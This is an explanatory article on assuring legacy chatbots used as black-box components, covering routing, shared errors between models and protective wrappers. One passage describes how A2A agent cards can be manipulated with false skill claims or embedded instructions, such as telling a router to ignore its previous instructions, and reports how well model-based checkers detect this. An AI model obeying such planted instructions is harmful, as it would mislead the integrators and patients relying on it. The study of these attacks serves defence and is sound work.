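# Legacy chatbots as black-box components: what can be assured without source code or training data

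## What it means to use a chatbot as a black box

A legacy chatbot is an old conversational program that an organisation still uses, sometimes long after the people who set it up have left. Organisations usually connect these programs to websites, booking databases and other chatbots as part of a larger system. An organisation uses a chatbot as a black box when it can send messages in and read what comes out, but cannot inspect what happens in between.

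"Legacy" has no settled meaning. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of ageing federal systems by the US Congress's audit office, the Department of Defense counts a system as legacy if it is due to retire within three years. NASA considers obsolescence, running costs and security, among other things, and some agencies have no standard definition. For chatbots, age matters less than whether anyone in the organisation can still change the program.

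The existing chatbot, seen as one part of the larger system, is a component. The integrator is the organisation that builds the system around a component it did not make, and the supplier is whoever makes, hosts or controls that component. Messages travel between the two through an interface, which may be a web address that accepts and returns text, or simply the chat window. A wrapper is software that the integrator puts between the component and everything else, so that all messages pass through it. Integrators turn to wrappers, as de C. Guerra, Rubira and colleagues (2004), in *A Dependable Architecture for COTS-Based Software Systems using Protective Wrappers*, explain, when changing the component is impossible or expensive, or when adding a feature outside it is easier. (The protective wrapper of their title is a stricter kind, which checks messages and acts on the unacceptable ones.)

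A rented chatbot is much like ready-made commercial software. It usually comes without a rigorous specification, so its description may be wrong or incomplete. Its makers did not know what systems it would become part of, and each new version can introduce new faults. Most commercial conversational agents come with little or no information about their inner workings, according to *One Agent To Rule Them All* (2022), a paper on combining several such agents. In that paper, the integrator works from a written description of each agent's skills and from the agents' replies.

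### Three kinds of chatbot

"Black box" can also describe how a program is built. *Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) sorts conversational programs into interpretable systems, made of parts a person can read, such as if-then rules, and black boxes, which are deep neural networks whose replies depend on a huge number of parameters acting together. For an integrator, the term instead describes a lack of access, so even a chatbot with forty plain rules is a black box to an integrator who does not have the rules. How much the integrator can work out from outside still depends a good deal on the kind of chatbot.

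A scripted chatbot follows paths that its makers wrote in advance. ELIZA, the first chatbot, released in 1966, matched the user's words against templates, so "I'm depressed" could produce the reply "I'm sorry to hear that you are depressed". A booking bot may ask for the city, then the date, and accept answers only in that order. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* compares scripted bots in health care to interactive flowcharts in which developers or subject experts have fixed every possible reply.

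An integrator who can't see a chatbot's script is missing a finite set of rules. Patient questioning can recover much of the script, though perhaps not all, since a rule triggered only by one rare word may never come up. The same question also won't always get the same answer. Wahde and Virgolin describe how AIML, a common scripting language, lets a bot store a user's details and pick at random among several replies.

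Few researchers have focused mainly on the safety of older mental-health chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains that pre-scripted content left little room for unpredictable output, so careful writing controlled most of the risk. That argument is reasonable for anyone who can read the script, but an integrator without access to it has to take the argument on trust.

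An intent-matching chatbot sorts each message into one of a list of purposes, called intents (such as "renew a prescription"), and returns the reply attached to that intent. Google's Dialogflow, a service for building such bots, is a typical example. The builder writes training phrases for each intent. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, the service compares a new message with those phrases, using hand-written grammar rules and a machine-learning model in parallel, and gives each candidate intent a confidence score from 0.0 to 1.0. It selects the highest-scoring intent if the score reaches a set threshold, and otherwise sends a stock reply such as "I didn't get that."

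The main difficulty is the boundaries between intents. Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives the example of a room-booking bot trained on "I'd like to book a room", which may wrongly respond to "I'd like to buy a book about rooms", and fixes this by adding the second sentence as a negative example. When the bot is closed, the integrator can still collect its finite set of replies but cannot see the boundaries between intents. A match that barely passed the threshold looks the same as a certain one. Retrieval chatbots, which are closely related, find the stored sentence most similar to the user's and return the response that originally followed it. A basic version compares weighted word counts, so it ignores word order and does not recognize synonyms.

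A generative chatbot composes each reply from scratch, word by word, using a language model, which is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which words tend to follow which. Not even the supplier has a list of its replies, so any set of answers the integrator collects is only a sample of what the chatbot could say.

An integrator often rents a whole system rather than a model alone. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model, the trained network itself, from the system that results when somebody adds a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. If a reply changes, the cause may be the model, a filter or the supplier's standing instructions, and the integrator may not be able to tell which from the reply alone.

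### Four things an integrator may lack

Asking about four things separately is more useful than calling a component simply open or closed. Source code is the program as programmers write and read it. Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learned in training and that largely determine its behaviour. Training data are the examples it learned those numbers from. Control over updates is the power to decide when the component changes and when it stops.

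An integrator can have one of these without having the next. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, run them and inspect them. A copy on the integrator's own server stays the same until the integrator replaces it, but the training data may still be unknown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score was about 40 out of 100. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. These scores cover every kind of disclosure, not only training data, but they show that a company can release its weights and still keep much else secret.

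A small scripted chatbot installed years ago on an office server may never change, and the integrator alone decides when to switch it off. But if the only surviving copy is in machine code, the integrator's staff can't read it.

Microsoft's LUIS, a hosted intent-matching service, shows what can happen without the fourth item. Microsoft stopped customers from creating new LUIS resources in October 2022 and later extended some functions to 31 March 2026. Since that date it has rejected every request to the service. Customers could export their intents and example sentences beforehand and use them to train a model in a successor service. But they lost the original trained model, and its replacement is a different one even if it was trained on the same sentences.

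| What the integrator holds | Source code | Model weights | Training data | Control over updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program on its own server, machine code only | No | None exist | None exist | Yes |
| Downloaded open-weight model, data undisclosed | Code to run it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hosted intent-matching service | No | No | Only the phrases it wrote | No |
| Hosted generative assistant | No | No | No | Usually no |

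### The scale from black-box to white-box access

Access to a model can fall anywhere between seeing only its replies and seeing everything. The usual scale comes from work on outside evaluators, who test advanced models for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the network's internal activity and the ability to retrain it on new examples. For an integrator, even a confidence score returned with each reply would be a small step from black-box towards grey-box access.

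Researchers disagree about whether knowledge of the training data counts as white-box access. Hurel and colleagues include it, along with the development documents. Charnock and colleagues separate access to a model from information about it, which suits an integrator better, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can examine every weight and still know almost nothing about the data. The term "white-box access" is therefore best reserved for the ability to inspect code, weights and internal activity. The older software literature also blurs the distinction between access and information. The "grey-box" view in de C. Guerra and colleagues comes from reading the supplier's technical articles and white papers, which provide information but no access.

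Integrators also tend to have less access than the term "black-box access" suggests. An evaluator with black-box access may get a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or one with its safety filters off, while the integrator gets the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on such a product can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits may prevent statistically significant results. It is disputed whether black-box access is ever enough for a safety argument.

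### Why organisations keep old chatbots

Even so, software engineers have long had reasons to hesitate before replacing an old system such as a chatbot. *A Survey of Legacy System Modernization Approaches* (Comella-Dorda, Wallnau and colleagues, 2000) notes that replacement means building from scratch, with staff who are busy maintaining the old system and may not know the new technology. The old system contains years of testing and business knowledge, and there is no guarantee that its replacement will work as well. Wrapping keeps the old system running and gives it a modern interface. Ideally, engineers need to study only its inputs and outputs, but in practice they sometimes have to examine its internals, which is a problem when they have no access to them.

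According to the same survey, screen scraping, a cheap wrapper that puts a new graphical interface on old text screens, pleases users but leaves the system as inflexible as before. A new chat window on an old chatbot has the same defect because it doesn't improve the answers.

Lost knowledge is a large part of the problem. GAO found two US Treasury systems, 59 and 51 years old, running on programming languages that fewer and fewer people can maintain. Replacement can also go badly. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts after 2001 to modernise its health records, then paused a fourth in 2023 after installing it in five medical centres. A chatbot is a far smaller system to replace, so these cases are better evidence of why organisations keep old chatbots than of how hard those chatbots are to replace.

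Those motives also apply to chatbots at California's community colleges. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026), an investigation with the news site CalMatters, found three districts paying from about $151,000 to nearly half a million dollars a year. Since 2021, the Los Angeles district has approved about $3.8 million in contracts and amendments that run to 2029. Its chatbot runs on a platform from the company Gravyty and draws on a library of questions and answers that staff at nine colleges help maintain and review at least once or twice a year.

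The reporters found that the bots handled common questions well and specific ones less well. East Los Angeles College's bot gave the name of a president who left in 2025 and the wrong hours for the financial aid office. Asked in Spanish whether enrolment requires a Social Security number, it sent the user to the registrar to update the number. At Fresno City College, whose bot also comes from Gravyty, a student got accurate information about free food on campus only after mistyping the question. The reporters repeated the test and got the same result.

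District officials attribute the errors to how colleges configure the tools and to the information behind them, not to the technology. That is plausible for the error about the former president, because staff can correct an entry in a library. It is less convincing for the free food question, because the right answer was evidently available and a spelling mistake determined whether the student saw it. That suggests a fault in how the chatbot matches questions to answers. Nobody can determine the cause of either error from the chat window.

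The districts have kept the bots because students use them. The Los Angeles colleges average 5,000 to 7,000 interactions a month, and officials argue that round-the-clock staff would cost far more. As of March 2026, the Los Angeles district planned to move all nine colleges to a new Gravyty platform that generates answers from college and external websites, at no extra cost under the existing contract. Santa Monica College had already made a similar change with another supplier, for $57,000 a year. Its bot did better on most questions, though at first it left out the campus wellness centre when asked about counselling. After such an upgrade, an integrator may have the same contract but a component that writes its own answers instead of choosing among prepared ones, so tests of the old component provide little evidence about the new one.

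### An invented example: the health service

One chat window can use all three kinds of chatbot. Suppose a health service's website handles 100,000 conversations a month, at least fourteen times the traffic of the Los Angeles colleges. The service wants patients to be able to type any question into a single box, and it plans to answer them using three chatbots it already owns or rents.

The first is a scripted bot that books and cancels appointments. It runs on the health service's own server and has not changed in years, but the contractor that wrote it has closed and left no source code. The second is an intent-matching bot that answers questions about medicines. Pharmacists at the health service wrote its training phrases and replies, and a supplier hosts the software that matches the phrases to the replies. The third is a generative assistant that handles everything else. A second supplier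 hosts it and can change it at any time, and the health service knows nothing about its training data.

The health service is the integrator for all three and has black-box access to each. At its volume, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand affects about a hundred people every month.

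## Combining closed chatbots through their interfaces

To offer the health service's three chatbots through a single interface, the integrator needs software that turns a patient's words into messages each bot can use, stores what the patient has already said, and picks which bot will answer.

### Translating messages and carrying context

Baez, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot integration in few patterns*, sorted 347 chatbot systems into eight integration patterns. Most were stand-alone bots, but two of the rarer patterns suit a component whose internals are inaccessible. An API caller collects the details a service needs and sends them in the format the service expects. A GUI agent operates the screen as a person would, clicking buttons and reading text. This may be the only way to connect an old bot whose only interface is a chat window.

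In those systems, users talk to the chatbot, and the older software runs behind it. The health service also has old chatbots behind the user-facing one, so its wrappers have to hold a conversation with them.

An intent usually comes with slots, which are details, such as a date, that the bot needs before it can act. A patient might type "Can I see the nurse on Tuesday about my knee?", but the scripted booking bot might ask for the clinic, then the date, then the time, and accept only one answer at a time. Its wrapper then has to pick out "nurse" and "Tuesday", supply each when the bot asks the matching question, and ask the patient for whatever is missing. It also has to work out from the wording of each reply how far the script has got. If the wrapper takes "Tuesday" to mean this week when the patient meant next week, the patient gets the wrong appointment. The booking bot has worked as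 its makers intended, and the error is the integrator's because the integrator wrote the translation.

Context is harder to share because each closed bot keeps its own. A chatbot uses stored details of a conversation to resolve ambiguous requests and fill slots, so a weather bot that has the user's location doesn't need to ask for it. But if a patient asks the medicines bot about a tablet's side effects and then types "Book me in to talk about it", the booking bot has no record of the tablet. The integrator has to keep its own record of the conversation and decide how much of it to send with each message. The bot misinterprets requests if it receives too little, but sending too much gives an outside supplier medical history it doesn't need.

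### Choosing a bot first, or ranking every reply

Early systems for combining several chatbots required knowledge of the bots' internals. *One Agent To Rule Them All* (2022) describes one that routed questions using the bots' internal knowledge graphs, and another, AlanaV2, that followed a handwritten order of preference, which only someone familiar with the bots could write. The paper defines the problem of combining bots whose internals are inaccessible, calls it black-box agent integration, and compares two solutions.

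A router can choose a bot before any bot has answered. The researchers did this by training a classifier on example questions that each bot could handle, or by comparing the user's question with each bot's published description. Alternatively, the system can send the question to every bot and show the best reply. A reply's similarity to the question is a poor guide to its quality. "Weather information is currently unavailable" closely resembles a question about the weather in Santa Clara but doesn't answer it. The researchers therefore built MARS (Multi Agent Response Selection), a model that scores each pair of question and reply between 0 and 1. They trained it on correct and incorrect replies so that it would learn to distinguish answers from merely related sentences.

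The researchers tested both approaches on 19 commercial agents, including Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and small bots for banking, recipes and coffee orders. Crowd workers wrote 5,550 questions and requests across 37 subject areas. Each one went to all 19 agents, and five workers then marked which replies resolved it. A reply counted as correct if at least three of the five accepted it.

| Method | Accuracy with 4 agents | Accuracy with 19 agents |
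|---|---|---|
| Ranking every reply with MARS | 79.70% | 83.55% |
| Choosing first, from example questions (best classifier) | 69.03% | 61.88% |
| Choosing first, from descriptions (best method) | 47.84% | 43.59% |
| Best single agent (Google Assistant) | 51.79% | 48.06% |

The paper reports that MARS outperforms the best single agent by 32%. In the 19-agent results, the gap is about 35 percentage points. The 32% figure seems to come from subtracting Google Assistant's score in the four-agent test.

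Adding agents improved the ranker's performance but worsened that of routers that chose an agent before getting a reply. For instance, several agents could handle some weather questions, and a router whose only information was that Alexa was good at weather could not predict that it would fail on questions about humidity. The ranker could detect the failure from the reply. On travel suggestions, where the agents overlapped a great deal, the ranker, MARS, scored 97% and the best classifier scored 57%.

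### Questions that no bot can answer

The 83.55% figure excludes more than a third of the test questions. Crowd workers accepted at least one reply for only 1,186 of the 1,850 questions, and the researchers scored only those. MARS picked an accepted reply for about 991 of them, so a user would have had a useful answer to about 54% of all the questions. Google Assistant alone resolved about 31% by the same measure, so combining the agents still helped a great deal.

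A system that cannot decline to answer will show a bad reply when it has no good one, because a ranker always has a highest-scoring reply. If the system had answered all 1,850 questions, the workers would not have accepted 859 of its replies (46%). If it had declined exactly the 664 unanswerable questions, only 195 of its 1,186 replies (16%) would have been bad.

No real router declines that neatly. The integrator has to set a score threshold below which the router declines, much as Dialogflow sends a stock reply when no intent scores high enough. Raising the threshold also holds back some good answers. To choose it, the integrator needs a test set that includes questions none of its bots can answer, in roughly the proportion that patients ask them. A router that chooses a bot before seeing any answers also needs a way to decline, as an extra "none of these" category. When the health service's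 router declines, the message should go to a fallback such as a nurse or the switchboard.

Crowd workers also can't always verify the replies they label. When a user asked how far a car could go before it ran out of fuel, Ford's driving assistant replied that the user should be able to cover about 532 miles. A crowd worker can see that this is the right sort of answer but can't check the number. A ranker trained on such labels learns which replies look right, so it may not distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one.

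### Sending every message to every bot

Collecting all the replies uses more network and computing resources, and *One Agent To Rule Them All* points out that the user must wait for the slowest agent. For a health service, the loss of privacy is more serious. In the 19-agent test, every question meant for the banking agent also went to the coffee shop agent. If the health service worked the same way, a patient's question about HIV medication would go to both outside suppliers, although only one hosts the medicines bot.

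Ranking also depends on unused replies having no effect, which is false for any bot that can act. If a patient types "Cancel my Tuesday appointment", the booking bot may cancel it before the ranker compares the replies, and discarding the bot's reply doesn't restore the appointment. If two bots can make bookings, one booking request may produce two appointments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. According to its official blog, a tool's maker can label the tool as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Client software should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, can destroy data, and is not safe to call twice. The labels are only hints, and the client must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

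An old booking bot has no labels showing which messages commit the health service to something, so the service has to find this out for itself. It can collect and rank replies from bots that only give information. If a bot might act, the service's router should choose one bot first and ask the patient to confirm before sending the message that makes the booking. The MCP specification likewise requires "explicit user consent" before a program invokes any tool (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Repeated requests also need care, because if the booking bot's reply gets lost and the wrapper sends the request again, the bot may book a second appointment.

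### Language models as routers

Research on routing has since moved from whole chatbots to language models. *RerouteGuard* (2026) defines a router as a classifier that picks a language model for each query. Most studies use only two models, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. Some routers look up similar past queries and use whichever model did best on them. Others predict how likely the strong model is to beat the weak one, or use a learned score of how well each model would do.

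*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of test questions. Several recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did no better than sending every query to the single best model. The leading methods had similar scores, and one of them mostly just grouped similar queries together. Routers did worst when few models could answer a query, which is when the choice of model matters most. When at most three of 20 small models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a correct one less than a quarter of the time.

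A language model can also do the routing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave GPT-5-mini each query with a summary of the strengths of 15 models and asked it to choose one. It sent every query to the model with the best overall score, so routing did no better than using that model alone, which was right 92.3% of the time. A perfect router would have reached 96.7%. According to Chen, when strong models disagree, the wording of a query contains little information about which one will be right.

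The components in the 2022 study were very different, so its gain of 35 points does not necessarily conflict with this. A banking agent and a recipe agent fail on different questions, whereas two strong general models mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. The health service's bots are more like the 2022 agents. Li and colleagues suggest that much of routers' gain comes from coarse distinctions, such as mathematics versus code, and the distinction between booking and everything else is at least as coarse. The distinction between the medicines bot and the general assistant is much finer. For example, "Can I drink at the wedding?" is a question about medicines if the patient is taking antibiotics, but the wording does not show this.

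A router, vote or other method that returns one of its components' answers can't be right when every component is wrong. Chen proves that its accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus the share of queries on which all the components fail. In the 2022 study, that ceiling was 64% of all the test questions. An integrator can estimate the ceiling for its own bots before building a router by giving them all the same set of questions with known answers.

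### Components that describe their own abilities

A router that chooses a bot before sending a query needs to know what each bot can do, and newer components supply that information themselves. Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 to let one AI agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders (Ghumare, 2026), dates the stable version to March 2026. A2A treats black-box access as normal, so the client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and many agents use both protocols. An identifier lets the client continue an earlier conversation with an agent, but the client still has to decide what to pass on from its conversations with other agents.

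Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, a description and a list of skills with example requests. A routing agent reads the skills to decide where to send work, and Ghumare tells builders that the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Companies that build customer-service bots already use these cards. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version with five fields, and the agent's publisher supplies the name, description and skills.

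A publisher can sign a card cryptographically. A valid signature proves that the card came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) note in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about skills, or instructions meant to sway the language model that reads it. They list ten ways to manipulate a card. Some are crude, such as telling the router to ignore its previous instructions. Others look like ordinary advertising, such as an unsupported claim of "94.7% accuracy". Signing is optional in A2A, and Google Cloud's trimmed card has no field for a signature.

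Software can look for such manipulation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains, found 310 public cards, and inserted attacks into copies of them. The best language model they tried as a checker caught 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection rates across nine models ranged from 26% to 92%. An integrator that relies on such a checker therefore has to test it too.

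Checkers of this kind examine only the text of a card, so a card that accurately describes last year's version of a bot would pass. Registries don't solve this problem either. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry. A2A also doesn't define what a skill means beyond its name, tags and examples. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a registry with "trust cards", which add certificate fingerprints, references to a transparency log, lifecycle status and a trust level. These mostly establish who an agent is and whether it is still in service, and they don't include a record of how well it performs. MCP has a similar problem. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found in *Breaking the Protocol* that it has no way to attest to a server's capabilities, so a server can claim any permissions.

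Even accurate descriptions may not help much with routing. The 2022 study took its descriptions from the agents' product pages, and using them to choose among 19 agents scored 43.59%, worse than sending everything to Google Assistant. Language models now interpret descriptions far better, but they can't recover missing information. The health service would do better to treat each card as a list of claims to test, and to route questions using its own record of which bot answered which kinds correctly.

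### Whether two bots can check each other

If nobody can inspect a bot, a second bot might still catch its mistakes. Suppose the health service puts every medicines question to both the medicines bot and the general assistant, shows the answer when they agree, and refers the question to a pharmacist when they don't. Suppose also each bot is wrong on 5% of questions.

If the assistant and the medicines bot each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, a twentieth of the rate for either bot alone. But if the assistant errs on 60% of the questions that the medicines bot gets wrong, both are wrong on 3%, twelve times as many, even though each bot is as accurate as before.

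Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the bots have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 when the errors are independent, 1 when the bots always err together), then

share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two bots that are each wrong on 5% of questions, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. The table below applies the formula to correlations that researchers have measured between language models. The researchers used other tasks, mostly with higher error rates, so the table's figures are only a rough guide to what a health service would see.

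| Correlation between errors | Where the figure comes from | Both wrong | Per 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0.25% | 250 |
| 0.25 | Gorbett and colleagues, written answers | 1.4% | about 1,400 |
| 0.39 | Kohli, nine models as judges | 2.1% | about 2,100 |
| 0.46 | Chen, 15 models on mixed questions | 2.5% | about 2,500 |
| 0.58 | The 60% example | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1 | Two bots that always err together | 5% | 5,000 |

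The second bot still helps in the 60% example. Out of 100,000 questions, the medicines bot gets 5,000 wrong. The assistant gets 2,000 of those right, so the two bots disagree and a pharmacist reads the questions. The pharmacist also reads 2,000 questions that the medicines bot got right and the assistant got wrong, which makes at least 4,000 questions read to catch 2,000 errors. Both bots get the remaining 3,000 wrong, but the pharmacist will also see some of these because the bots can give different wrong answers.

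### Why independent work does not guarantee independent errors

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs, a method called N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss their work. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

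Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so cases that the paper's test statistic implies for independent errors. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The students made mistakes in the same places without copying one another, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

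Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and they concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some systems they describe used a second program more cautiously. On a Swedish railway, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. Sending disagreements to a pharmacist follows the same principle.

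### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their makers use similar methods and much of the same public text. When models give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers can't reveal the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. (This differs from the 60% in the example above, which is the chance that the second bot errs at all when the first one does.) In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

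Adding more chatbots helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from the other in 1,000 pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the same formula, two such judges are equivalent to about 1.4.

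That study counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people about sentences that are often ambiguous, and the shortfall shrank on tasks where the models were more accurate. Models also share errors on questions with definite answers, however. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models had implied. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

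There is only weak evidence that buying chatbots from different companies reduces the errors they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of choosing models from different families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second chatbot would usually help more than choosing one that differs more from the first, though Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors.

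### When two bots run on the same model

An integrator may not know that its two bots are the same model under different names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement linking the two. A shared model would explain this, but outsiders can't confirm it. None of the 14 fields in an A2A agent card identifies the underlying model, though one identifies the organisation that publishes the agent. Even if a supplier truthfully discloses which model it uses, it may switch to another later.

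The health service can look for signs of a shared model by comparing the two bots' wrong answers. If these nearly always match, the bots probably share a model or a source of information. Different wrong answers are only weak evidence of separate models, because standing instructions and filters can make the same model answer differently.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no answer key. The integrator gives both bots two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both bots accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check finds only contradictions, so it can't distinguish two bots that accept only the false statement from two that accept only the true one. Errors of this undetected kind made up between 22% and 70% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

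All of these measurements compare language models with one another, but the health service's medicines bot matches questions to replies that pharmacists wrote. Its main error is choosing the wrong reply, while the general assistant can invent a fact. This difference is a good reason to expect the two to share fewer errors than two language models would, provided the assistant answers each question before it sees the medicines bot's reply. A vaguely worded question could still lead both to answer wrongly, much as students at two universities made mistakes on the same geometry.

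Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because shared failures would be too rare to observe. Shared errors are common enough to observe when each chatbot is wrong on one question in twenty. On 1,000 medicines questions with pharmacist-approved answers, two such bots would be expected to share two or three errors if their errors were independent, and thirty in the 60% example. The health service could use a test of that size to find out which is closer to the truth for its own two bots.

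## What a protective wrapper can and cannot enforce

Comparing two chatbots catches only the errors they don't share. A protective wrapper checks messages against rules the integrator wrote, so it doesn't depend on a second chatbot being right. The idea comes from research on off-the-shelf software that engineers wanted to use in critical systems but couldn't see inside.

### Writing rules for a component nobody can inspect

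*On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items* (Popov, Riddle and colleagues, 2001) sets out a general method for designing protective wrappers ("protectors") for off-the-shelf (OTS) items. It assumes that the integrator may have only black-box access. The integrator first writes acceptable behaviour constraints, then programs the wrapper to watch inputs and outputs for warning signs, and finally chooses a recovery action for each sign.

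The constraints express the integrator's own view of how the component and the rest of the system should interact. The integrator can draw them from the supplier's description, the narrower job it wants done, bug reports, and behaviour so unacceptable that it needs a rule even if nobody knows whether it is likely. Popov and colleagues also compare what the system requires with what the component provides. They treat any function the system doesn't require as a possible threat, and they count bugs as such functions. The health service's general assistant can probably give legal advice, so the service needs a constraint for that.

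The wrapper protects the component and the rest of the system from each other, so warning signs can appear in the component's inputs or outputs. An input may be malformed, outside the range in which the component has been tested, or within a range where users know it fails. An output may break the component's own format, contradict what came before, or endanger whatever receives it. Some signs prove an error, while others only suggest one. In the paper's boiler example, an order to turn the burner off while the temperature is low and falling is plainly wrong. A temperature that changes faster than in any test shows only that the controller is in untested conditions.

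The wrapper may alert an operator, substitute a safe message, send the request to a simpler trusted service, or let the message through and check what follows more closely. It may also restart the component or switch it off. It can undo something only if the component's ordinary interface provides a way. Popov and colleagues warn against assuming that wrappers are simple. A wrapper is also software, so it has its own bugs, and it may fail in the same cases as the component.

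### The steam-boiler experiment

*Wrapping the Future* (Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, 2004) describes a trial of this method on a simulation, supplied by Honeywell, of a real coal-fired steam boiler and its control system. The component was a PID controller, a standard device that corrects a measured value according to how far it is from its target, how long it has been off, and how fast it is changing. The researchers deliberately ignored the controller's inner workings. They had no full specification of it and only limited information about the boiler, so they wrote an approximate specification as a set of acceptable behaviour constraints.

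The wrapper repeatedly checked the signals going into and out of the controller. It looked for signals that were missing, broke a set limit, or oscillated too widely or too fast. Anderson, Feng and colleagues (2002) had already reported on this detection stage. The researchers then gave the wrapper three recovery actions:

- H1: reset the signal to a normal value and alert the operator.
- H2: wait to see if the error goes away. If it doesn't, send an alarm and wait again. If it still doesn't, carry out H3.
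- H3: shut the system down and send an alarm.

The action depended mainly on which signal was in error. Too little water in the boiler's drum exposes the tubes to heat stress, too much can cause corrosion, and excessive steam pressure can cause an explosion. Errors in the drum level or steam pressure therefore got the strongest response.

| Error | Action |
|---|---|
| Any error in the controller's outputs | H1 |
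| Any error in the configuration settings | H1 |
| An error in any input other than drum level or steam pressure | H2 |
| Excessive oscillation in drum level or steam pressure | H2 |
| Any other error in drum level or steam pressure | H3 |

To test the wrapper, the researchers injected faults into the simulation. Some faults added a constant bias or random noise to the signals, or froze a signal at its previous value or a random one. Others affected the controller's calculations by briefly setting values to zero or overwriting its control parameters.

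A preliminary look at the data indicated that the wrapper was "very effective in reducing serious failures of the boiler system". Anderson and colleagues did not report how many failures occurred with and without the wrapper, or how many false alarms it raised. The experiment is good evidence that engineers can build a working wrapper around a closed controller with little information, but it doesn't show how many faults such a wrapper would miss. *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) still called for experiments to document those rates.

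Two years later, Chen and May's *New Design Techniques for Enhancing Fault Tolerant COTS Software Wrappers* measured how many component failures got past a wrapper. The test used a simulated protection system for a nuclear plant, with "smart" sensors as the closed components. Three sensors measured each quantity, and the wrapper compared their readings, then either averaged those that agreed or reported that it had no valid value. Of 512 simulated failures, no arrangement missed more than about a tenth, judging by the scale of the paper's chart. Two wrappers together missed fewer failures than a single wrapper, and the pair whose own faults overlapped least missed the fewest.

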